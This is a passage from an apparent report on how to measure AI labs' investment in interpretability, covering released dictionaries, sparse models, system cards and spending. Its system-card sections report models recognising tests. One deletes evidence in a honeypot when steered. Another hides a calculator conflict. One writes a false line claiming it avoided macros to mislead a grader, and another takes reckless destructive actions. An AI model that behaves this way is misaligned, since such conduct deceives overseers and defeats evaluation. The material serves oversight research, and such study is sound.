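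*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, released all the dictionaries trained for its main suite. They covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model, and a few layers of the 27-billion version. Together they had more than 30 million features, about as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary had for a single layer. Training them took more than 20 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Figures for the inputs to interpretability research are rarely public.

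### Why dictionaries for the best models stay private

Templeton and colleagues write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", so they did not report its size and left the units off some charts. Publishing the dictionary would have revealed the model's width, which is a strong clue to its size. To rebuild a layer's activity, a dictionary stores a grid of numbers with one column for each feature and one row for each number the layer uses to represent a token. Anyone who downloaded the grid could learn the width by counting the rows.

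A dictionary is also of little use to people who don't have the model, because it takes the model's internal activity as input. Customers who use Claude or GPT-4 through an app see only text. Lieberum and colleagues similarly say that dictionaries for proprietary models are harder for other researchers to build on. Amodei also hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, which is a further reason to keep the best tools private.

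A count of released dictionaries partly measures how open a company is with its models. Google DeepMind can publish dictionaries for its open Gemma models without exposing Gemini, its main commercial family. Neither version of Gemma Scope covers Gemini. If two companies each had 30 people training dictionaries, one on open models and the other on closed ones, the first might release hundreds and the second none.

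### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. To the team's knowledge, it is the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters.

The tools cover ten models, because Gemma 3 comes in five sizes and each size has a basic version and a chat version. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer of every model has sparse autoencoders at three places and a set of transcoders for the MLP. Each comes in two widths and two levels of sparsity. The transcoders also come with and without a direct connection from input to output, which handles the simple part of the layer's calculation. The number for each layer is:

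(3 × 2 × 2) + (2 × 2 × 2) = 20

Counting only the places covered gives four for each layer, a fifth as many. Neither count includes the larger dictionaries for four selected layers of each model, or the networks that read several layers at once to find features spread across them.

The first Gemma Scope required about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of storage, so storage grew almost fivefold in 16 months. The number of authors fell from ten to six in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which credits McDougall with leading "the bulk of this project". The team adapted the training code from the first release and saved time by building the multi-layer networks from finished single-layer ones.

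The comparison shows that storage can grow fivefold without an increase in staff. But the shorter list doesn't prove that the project took less work. McDougall and colleagues say the engineering was harder than before, and they thank two of the first paper's authors for earlier work that the second paper reused.

### How releases lag behind effort

Google DeepMind's team publicly gave sparse autoencoder (SAE) research lower priority in March 2025, after disappointing tests. In the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, dated 16 September, the researchers describe themselves as "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". The team didn't release the tools until December, 18 days after it announced its pragmatic programme. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page lists 26 January 2026 as the expected date for finishing the data uploads and feature labels.

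An outsider who measured effort by release dates would conclude that Google DeepMind's work on dictionaries peaked in December 2025, nine months after the team had turned to other subjects. Releasing Gemma Scope 2 was consistent with that decision, because giving existing tools to other researchers is different from trying to improve the technique. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says that this work is now a lower priority but that it still hopes the tools will be useful.

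The release used some of the research behind the change of direction. In March, Smith and colleagues compared ways of adapting dictionaries to chat models and found that briefly training an existing dictionary on chat conversations worked about as well as training a new one from scratch. McDougall and colleagues then used the brief training, which takes less compute, for all the chat versions.

OpenAI's 2024 release shows a similar lag. Gao and colleagues credit their dictionary for GPT-4 to the "Superalignment Interpretability team", but the paper came out on 6 June, after OpenAI had broken up the Superalignment team. Willison pointed out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that the nine authors included Sutskever and Leike, who had already left. A count by release date would show new investment just after the team had ended.

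The number of releases can move in the opposite direction from effort. In a hypothetical team, ten people develop dictionaries in 2024 and publish none. In 2025, eight move to other subjects, and the remaining two finish and release the dictionaries. Releases rise from zero to one while staff on the project fall by 80 per cent. The release still proves that people did the work, so it sets a minimum for past effort, but its date is a poor guide to when they did it.

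### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

A dictionary is an attempt to untangle a network that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train networks that were less tangled from the start. A transformer is the usual design for a language model, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

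The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a single or a double one. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the model was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit, performance collapsed, which suggests that the model relied on the circuit.

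The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers which type it is. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A different circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over all the text so far. The researchers correctly predicted from this that a long list would cause the model to make errors. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

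OpenAI released the weights of every sparse model in the paper, along with the circuits and the code for viewing them. The models do little besides complete short pieces of Python, so publishing them gave away little of commercial value. Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) dates the release to February 2026, but OpenAI published the work on 13 November 2025, so anyone using Neuronpedia's dates would count it in the wrong year.

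Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. The researchers also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones. The paper includes early experiments with the first approach, in which changing a feature in a sparse model produced the expected change in an ordinary model linked to it.

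### Anthropic's tools for open models

Since 2025, Anthropic has usually developed a method on Claude and then released a version for other companies' open models. It published its circuit-tracing research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025 and the code two months later. Anthropic acknowledges that the fellows who wrote the software used transcoders from Gemma Scope to trace circuits in Gemma 2. The tool therefore depended partly on Google DeepMind's investment.

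Michael Hanna, one of those fellows, was still maintaining the software in the summer of 2026, according to Neuronpedia. A count of releases doesn't include maintenance, although a tool that nobody maintains soon stops working with new models.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more expensive tool, which uses one copy of a model to describe internal activity in writing and another copy to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activity accurate. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them, but the trained versions that outsiders can download are for open models. The code is public, so others can train their own. Andy Xu trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia found that it worked surprisingly well for simple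 concepts but could not reproduce Anthropic's example of a model planning a rhyme.

The Jacobian lens is much cheaper. Anthropic introduced it on 6 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026). A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that shows how much a slight change in each part of the input changes each part of the result. Averaging many Jacobians gives one grid for each layer, which researchers can use to turn the layer's activity into a list of words that the model represents internally but may not write. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the lens by sorting the activity into clusters, fitting a Jacobian to each, and discarding most of the clusters that gave poor readings.

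Within a week of the lens's launch, Neuronpedia added it to ten more models, including some of OpenAI's open models, and offered ready-made lenses for 36 models in all, the largest with 70 billion parameters. By number of models covered, the lens is a bigger release than Gemma Scope 2. However, each lens takes far fewer resources to make than a full set of dictionaries, and Neuronpedia did much of the work of extending the lens to new models.

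### Choosing a unit

The number of dictionaries depends heavily on how one counts variants. The first Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries, or more than 2,000 if versions with different sparsity levels count separately. Training the extra versions takes computing power, but once the code works, a researcher can produce them by changing a setting.

Parameters have a similar problem. A dictionary stores one grid for turning activity into features and another for turning features back into activity, so:

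parameters ≈ 2 × D × F

Suppose a layer uses 2,000 numbers to represent each token. A dictionary with 16,384 features then has about 66 million parameters, and one with 262,144 features has about 1 billion. The second is 16 times larger but doesn't need 16 times as many researchers. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* page lists 0.4 billion parameters, most of which the training method sets to zero. Gemma Scope 2 has at least 2,500 times as many parameters as that model, but each project's paper has six authors.

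Storage mostly reflects how a team organises its training:

storage = tokens × D × bytes per number × places in the model

Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store the activations from 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They used 4 bytes for each number, and using 2 would have halved the total. They kept the data because storing it for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as generating it again. A team that regenerated the data each time would report hardly any storage but have a larger computing bill.

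Downloads measure interest from outsiders, and the counts are patchy. OpenAI's page for the sparse model showed 1,309 downloads in a month in early 2026. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page has no count because the dictionaries are in separate collections and the site doesn't track downloads for the page. Download totals can also include many downloads by one person, and they leave out anyone who uses only the hosted demonstration.

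Later papers are better evidence that a tool was useful. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 within five months of its release. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continued OpenAI's research with funding from Pivotal Research. It also cites a critique that the circuits may be easy to read but not faithful to how the models work. But such papers reflect other people's effort, and they appear even later than the tool.

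Of all these units, computing power is the closest measure of what a developer invested. Lieberum and colleagues reported a computing figure for Gemma Scope that outsiders can compare with other projects, but Google DeepMind's announcement of the much larger Gemma Scope 2 includes no such figure.

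## Interpretability in system cards

A system card can show that a company uses interpretability to judge its own products, whereas a released tool shows only that the company did some research. The card shows this when it reports, alongside the company's other safety tests, what researchers found by examining the inside of a model before it went on sale.

System cards are evidence that a developer uses interpretability, but they reveal little about the size of its team. Three people could produce an impressive chapter, while a team of 50 could spend a year on basic research that never appears in a card. Still, if every new model's card includes an interpretability chapter, somebody has to do that work each time.

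### Why counting the word misleads

System cards differ too much in length to be compared by counting how often each contains the word "interpretability". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has about 150 pages, 26 of them on the model's internals. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, describes the company's cards as "simple, structured overviews". The longer document would probably contain the word more often even if both companies had done the same work.

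Companies also differ in what they include in a system card. Google DeepMind assesses severe risks in separate documents, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so a search of the card alone could miss relevant work. A company may also release a model without a card. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, which critics said broke public commitments. That model would have scored zero on a word count, regardless of how much interpretability work Google had done.

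Rules also affect what system cards contain. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't require interpretability, so it can make cards longer without any change in interpretability research. Companies' own policies have a similar effect. The tests that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires were in the last chapter of the Sonnet 4.5 card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which goes through the November 2026 card, shows that they had moved to the second chapter by then.

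Cards can change after publication, so any count or grade applies to one version. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes a notice that the company may update its cards.

### A five-step scale

Asking how the developer used the method is more useful. The scale below was made for this comparison, and other people might define its levels differently.

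| Step | Name | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | Nothing about the model's internals |
| 2 | Mentioned as research | Interpretability as a subject the company studies, with no result for this model |
| 3 | Analysis reported | Findings from an examination of this model's internals |
| 4 | Analysis cited in a conclusion | A stated judgement about the model that relies partly on those findings |
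| 5 | Running in deployment | A method that reads the model's internals while customers use it |

The scale uses the middle definition of interpretability, so reading a model's written reasoning doesn't count. It ranks research by how close it comes to the product, not by how much work it took, so a single probe for misuse would reach step 5 even if it took little work to build.

The sample is one flagship model a year from each of three developers.

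| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2: 2 at most | Claude 3: 2 at most | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 4 | Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2: at least 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4: not graded | o1: not graded | GPT-5: not graded | GPT-6 Astra: not graded |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0: not graded | Gemini 1.5: not graded | Gemini 3 Pro: not graded | Gemini 4 Argon: not graded |

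A card marked "not graded" may still include interpretability work, and only a search of the whole card could establish that it has none. Eight of the twelve cards are ungraded, so this sample is not enough to rank the developers.

The evidence does support one trend, Anthropic's move from step 2 at most to step 4 in a year. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 card that its evaluation tools included some from mechanistic interpretability "for the first time", so its 2023 and 2024 cards can't have reported such tests, though they could have reported a simple probe.

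### Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested

When Google DeepMind's team changed direction, it cited an experiment in which steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8 per cent. That experiment was part of a longer investigation. During training, the model had become more likely to point out that it was being tested. Models seldom misbehave after saying this, so a good score might not carry over to real use. Researchers could discard the transcripts in which a model mentions the test, but that fails if a model can recognise a test without saying so.

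To check whether the model recognized tests without saying so, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer. They compared an early version of the model with the final one and listed the features whose activity had grown most. Four stood out on tests of misalignment: fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about rationalism and AI safety. The feature for fake content grew more than any other on two of the test sets, including one made up of "honeypots", artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. For the honeypots, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the increase. Feature activity barely changed on ordinary documents.

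Another method exaggerated the difference between two models. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The researchers combined the scores of Sonnet 4.5 and an older model:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

The combined model is Sonnet 4.5 when α is 0 and the older model when α is −1. Setting α to 1 doubles the difference between them. The amplified model more often mentioned being tested, and did so earlier. Anthropic put this experiment in its "white-box" section, but the experiment uses only the scores the models produce, so it wouldn't count as interpretability under the middle definition.

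Neither result shows that the recognition affected behaviour. For that, the researchers turned to steering. They chose 14 patterns of internal activity, ten of them features and four the differences between pairs of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". If h is the model's activity, v is the pattern and s is the strength, then steering replaced h at every token with:

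h′ = h − s × v

| Test | Unsteered model remarked on the test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered (highest) | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not stated |

In one honeypot, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing the company's techniques with students. An upcoming compliance scan could expose this, but a maintenance window gave the model a chance to delete the evidence without being recorded. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the pattern for being tested, it deleted them. Longer simulated conversations gave similar results. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and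 did not pursue aims of its own.

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random features. This caused no misaligned actions, which is evidence that disturbing the model isn't enough to make it misbehave. But they didn't match the random features in size to the four patterns from prompt pairs, only to the other features, so the control is weaker for those four, one of which produced the result of about 8 per cent. The figures in the table are the highest of 14 attempts, and the researchers chose the strengths partly to make effects visible. Most patterns produced rates of 1 to 5 per cent or zero, and the increase on research sabotage came from as little as one prompt in 50.

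Like Google DeepMind's team, Anthropic could not rule out that a pattern also encoded information about good behaviour, but thought it unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention right or wrong. In another check, the researchers sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model without steering it. When the model had not remarked on the test, the activity of the four features only weakly predicted whether it misbehaved.

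Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in ways that didn't depend on this. Even with that recognition suppressed, the final model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, an outside news report, also stressed that the findings don't suggest the model is secretly misaligned. Anthropic's conclusion meets step 4 because it is about the model and relies on evidence from the model's internals.

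Anthropic chose the model's safety level, and therefore its safeguards, based on automated tests of the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous research, not on this conclusion. The company didn't mention the model's internals when it explained the choice.

### Natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

A list of features still needs a person to interpret it. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used in early 2026 to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, produce sentences instead. The method has two parts, each built from a copy of the model under study. Call the activity at one layer, for one token, h:

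verbaliser: h → z, a text of up to about 500 tokens

reconstructor: z → ĥ, a new list of numbers

Training makes ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible, which works only if the text carries information about h.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because a language model has never received internal activity in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both parts on summaries that another Claude model had written. Joint training followed, in which the rebuilding error set the verbaliser's reward and the reconstructor learned from the same attempts by ordinary error correction. The researchers tracked progress with this score:

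score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of h)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still leave out 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activity.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, as though the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", it still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. This is the most convincing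 of the cases, because the descriptions led to a fact that anyone with the training data could check.

In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers inferred that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked this by tracing how sparse autoencoder features influenced the answer, and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

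A model may also recognise a test without saying so, which is harder to check because nobody can observe what a model believes. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, had the method describe each one, and flagged the response if a grading model judged that any description showed recognition of a test. This flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it was being tested. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests.

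Flagging a response on the strength of any one of 50 descriptions makes false alarms more likely. If the grader wrongly flags a fraction p of descriptions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm for a whole response is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

An error rate of one in a thousand would produce false alarms on about 5 per cent of responses. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also caution. The method can miss cases too. On a blackmail test, the model remarked on being tested in more responses than the method flagged, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long answer.

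The comparisons went in the expected direction. Steering the model towards recognising tests raised the flagged share, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting 11 tests to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also tried the method on a problem with a known answer. An earlier Anthropic project had trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. They could find the cause with natural language autoencoders without seeing the model's training data, which Anthropic had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the output of a natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring system, so an auditor who picked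 the wrong layer could have missed the cause.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes were right more often than details, and true claims tended to recur from one token to the next. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means.

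The method takes so much compute that it can only be used on selected transcripts. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the joint training took 36 hours on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours. Describing one token requires generating about 500 tokens, and describing a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. The method therefore can't be used to monitor every conversation in deployment, whereas a probe can.

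### Anthropic's cards in 2026

In April, Anthropic published Claude Mythos Preview's card, which again had a separate section on the model's internals. *Section 4b*, an online digest of the card, describes a pipeline that sampled transcripts throughout the later stages of training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same digest, lists "avoiding suspicion" among the features. This is now routine monitoring rather than a one-off study, but it ran during training, so it falls short of step 5.

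The audit of Mythos Preview also found a small deception. The model was told to complete a task without macros (stored shortcuts for a series of commands), but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder described the line as a way to mislead a grader. The model's written output did not mention this.

Two later cards clearly reach step 4. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability showed it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic could have established the recklessness by observing the model's behaviour, but not the awareness. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

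Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog, cites a figure from pages 171 to 176 of the June card. In coding exercises with a high risk of cheating, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. Cards have also grown longer, since the entire Sonnet 4.5 card has fewer than 171 pages.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models released on 9 November are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they share a grade. For their system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 had scores of 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per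 cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't reveal how the model's behaviour changed. Awareness could have made it more careful or less, by a little or a lot. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of tests affects its confidence in the model's safety, which points towards step 4. Without an estimate of the effect, though, readers can't tell how far the finding altered the company's conclusion, so the grade is "at least 3". For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had produced such an estimate by suppressing the awareness and measuring the result.

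### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cards in 2026

OpenAI studied a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, whose system card has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. Because the study relies on written reasoning, it earns no grade on the five-step scale and can't detect awareness that the model never writes down. OpenAI summarised Astra's improvements in terms of behaviour, such as safer responses to requests for help with fraud or violent attacks.

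OpenAI also used "probes" to find refusals in tests of dangerous knowledge, so that it could count each refusal as a success and calculate the most the model might know. OpenAI was using an interpretability method to score its tests if these probes were classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, but not if they were classifiers that read its answers. In the first case, the card might qualify for step 3.

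Google DeepMind's index dates the latest version of the Gemini 4 Argon card to 13 October 2026, but a date alone is not enough to assign a grade. In November 2025, the company's framework for severe risks still described an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, while Anthropic was already examining models' internals for signs of it. This suggests a difference in what the two companies reported, but not necessarily in what they did.

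### Findings that change nothing, and methods nobody reports

An interpretability chapter could be mostly for display. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares cards from four developers, proposes a demanding test of whether an outside reader can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For interpretability, Sonnet 4.5's card connects measured behaviour to a safety claim, but doesn't connect that claim to the choice of safeguards.

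Anthropic's later documents give mixed evidence. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in part, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment", and such assessments now include work on internals. But in the card for Fable and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

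A dated record of a decision would answer this objection. For example, Anthropic could show that it delayed a release or retrained a model because of something researchers saw inside it. The faulty Russian examples come close, since a finding about the model's internals revealed a defect that the company could repair. The evidence would be complete if Anthropic said that it had removed those examples and that the language switching then stopped. It would be even better if a company announced in advance what result would make it hold a model back, because it couldn't then choose afterwards which findings mattered.

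Developers may also use methods they don't report. Google DeepMind set up a subteam in 2025 to put probes into its products, so a card that didn't mention probes would be poor evidence that Gemini doesn't use them. A developer might also choose not to disclose a probe that detects misuse, in case attackers learn to evade it. A low grade therefore shows only that a company has disclosed little.

Developers could settle this by stating in every card whether any method reads the model's internals in testing or in deployment, even when the answer is no. They could confirm that a detector exists without explaining how to defeat it. Outside assessors could then check the answer. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire and three other organisations places such assessors inside the company, and their list of the methods in use would be stronger evidence than the card.

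## Money, computing power and outside researchers

Spending would be the most direct measure of investment, because it puts everything a developer contributes into one unit:

cost of interpretability = staff + computing power + outside work

Developers hardly ever publish how much they spend on interpretability each year. With those figures, anyone could see whether a company was spending more, and could divide the amount by its research budget to find interpretability's share.

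### Why the cost is hard to see

US accounting rules require companies to disclose how much they spent on research and development, but not to divide it by subject. In their 2024 annual reports, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a single total of $49.3 billion, and Meta reported $43.9 billion. Those totals include work on phones, self-driving cars and virtual-reality headsets, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether interpretability spending rose or fell.

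Even a company's own accountants would struggle to price the computing power used for interpretability, because projects share it. For example, a probe that checks every conversation for misuse reads activity the model already produces when it answers the customer. Ordinary ways of dividing this shared cost include counting only the probe's extra calculations, which cost almost nothing, and charging it a tenth of the cost of running the model, which is expensive.

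When a developer does report an amount of computing power, an outsider can turn it into a rough price. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope took a little over a fifth of the computing power behind GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, so a fifth is about 6.3 × 10²². If a modern chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice and rents for $3 an hour, the bill is:

6.3 × 10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 44,000 chip-hours, or about $130,000

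At the same assumed price, the 576 chip-hours of joint training for one of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders would cost about $1,700. These sums leave out failed attempts, storage and salaries. One experienced researcher could easily cost more in a year than the chip time for either project. Finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, which Anthropic judged impractical, is one of the other projects that would cost far more.

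### What Anthropic's filing discloses

Anthropic had the most papers in the one direct count of interpretability papers, so its financial accounts would be especially useful. Its *S-1*, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, made some of them public on 26 October 2026. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results for another quarter.

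According to R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent on their continuing research. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion over the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Neither figure shows how much went to interpretability, or even to safety research as a whole.

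The two figures also overlap. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in those six months and an operating loss of $693 million, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports. Its operating costs were therefore:

16.286 + 0.693 = $16.979 billion

Research and computing spending add up to $18.685 billion, which is $1.7 billion more than the company's total operating costs. If both figures are part of those costs, at least $1.7 billion must be counted in both. The overlap could be much larger, since training an experimental model is research and also uses computing power.

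Spending on a large interpretability team could be hard to detect in totals of this size. A team of 100 people who each cost $1 million a year, including their computing power, would cost $50 million over six months, or about 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's research spending. Doubling the team would raise the total by another 0.5 per cent. By comparison, Rijo's revenue and profit figures imply that Anthropic's operating costs rose from about $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third.

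Costs can also rise without any additional research. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. It wrote that short-term computing power costs significantly more than comparable power under multi-year contracts. An interpretability team could therefore have cost more in the third quarter than in the previous one while using the same number of chips.

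The largest figure in the amended filing is about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has committed to pay this over roughly two decades but has not yet spent it. Most of the chips will presumably be used to train and run commercial models.

A prospectus normally gives the size of a company's whole workforce, which is the denominator for calculating the share of staff who work on interpretability. The number of interpretability researchers still has to come from team members or author lists.

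Anthropic says it has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against other aims, including the responsible development of advanced AI, but this duty sets no minimum budget for any kind of research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, a lack of detail about safety spending in a document for investors is weak evidence that the spending is low.

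In November, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its own definition of progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI. As AI agents take on more research, costs move from salaries to computing power. A headcount would then miss more of the effort, and a single research total still wouldn't show which subjects the agents worked on.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

Companies sometimes announce how much they intend to invest. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem the team was working on, over the next four years.

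The words "to date" in OpenAI's promise fixed the amount at its 2023 level, although the company's capacity was growing quickly. It was unclear whether the team would have a fifth of the 2023 capacity every year or gradually use up that amount. The table shows how much these details matter for a hypothetical company that has 100 units of computing power in 2023 and triples its capacity every year.

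| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A fifth of current capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 |

By 2026, the team gets 108 times as much under the most generous reading of the promise as under the least generous. Under the middle reading, 20 units a year, the team's share of the company's capacity falls from 20 per cent to 0.7 per cent even if the company keeps the promise.

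OpenAI appears not to have kept its promise, even on a modest reading of it. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that its allocation never came close to 20 per cent. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, but they were anonymous, and former employees may have had grievances. Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His statement makes the shortage credible, but the 20 per cent claim still depends on the anonymous sources.

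In August 2024, after the team had ended, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He presented this as the promise from July 2023, but it was broader, because company-wide safety efforts can include protecting current products, which OpenAI had to do anyway. A company can meet such a target by classifying more of its existing work as safety.

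OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on interpretability among other subjects. If the team had received the full 20 per cent of computing power it was promised, that would have shown a large investment in alignment, but not how much of it went to interpretability.

OpenAI's more recent pledge about outside evaluators had a similar problem. Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed in November with Goodfire and three other organisations, but argues that they fall short of employee-level access. This gives some support to Amodei's view that Anthropic's example influences its rivals, but it also suggests that a rival can make the same promise before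 it does the same work.

### Goodfire's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic

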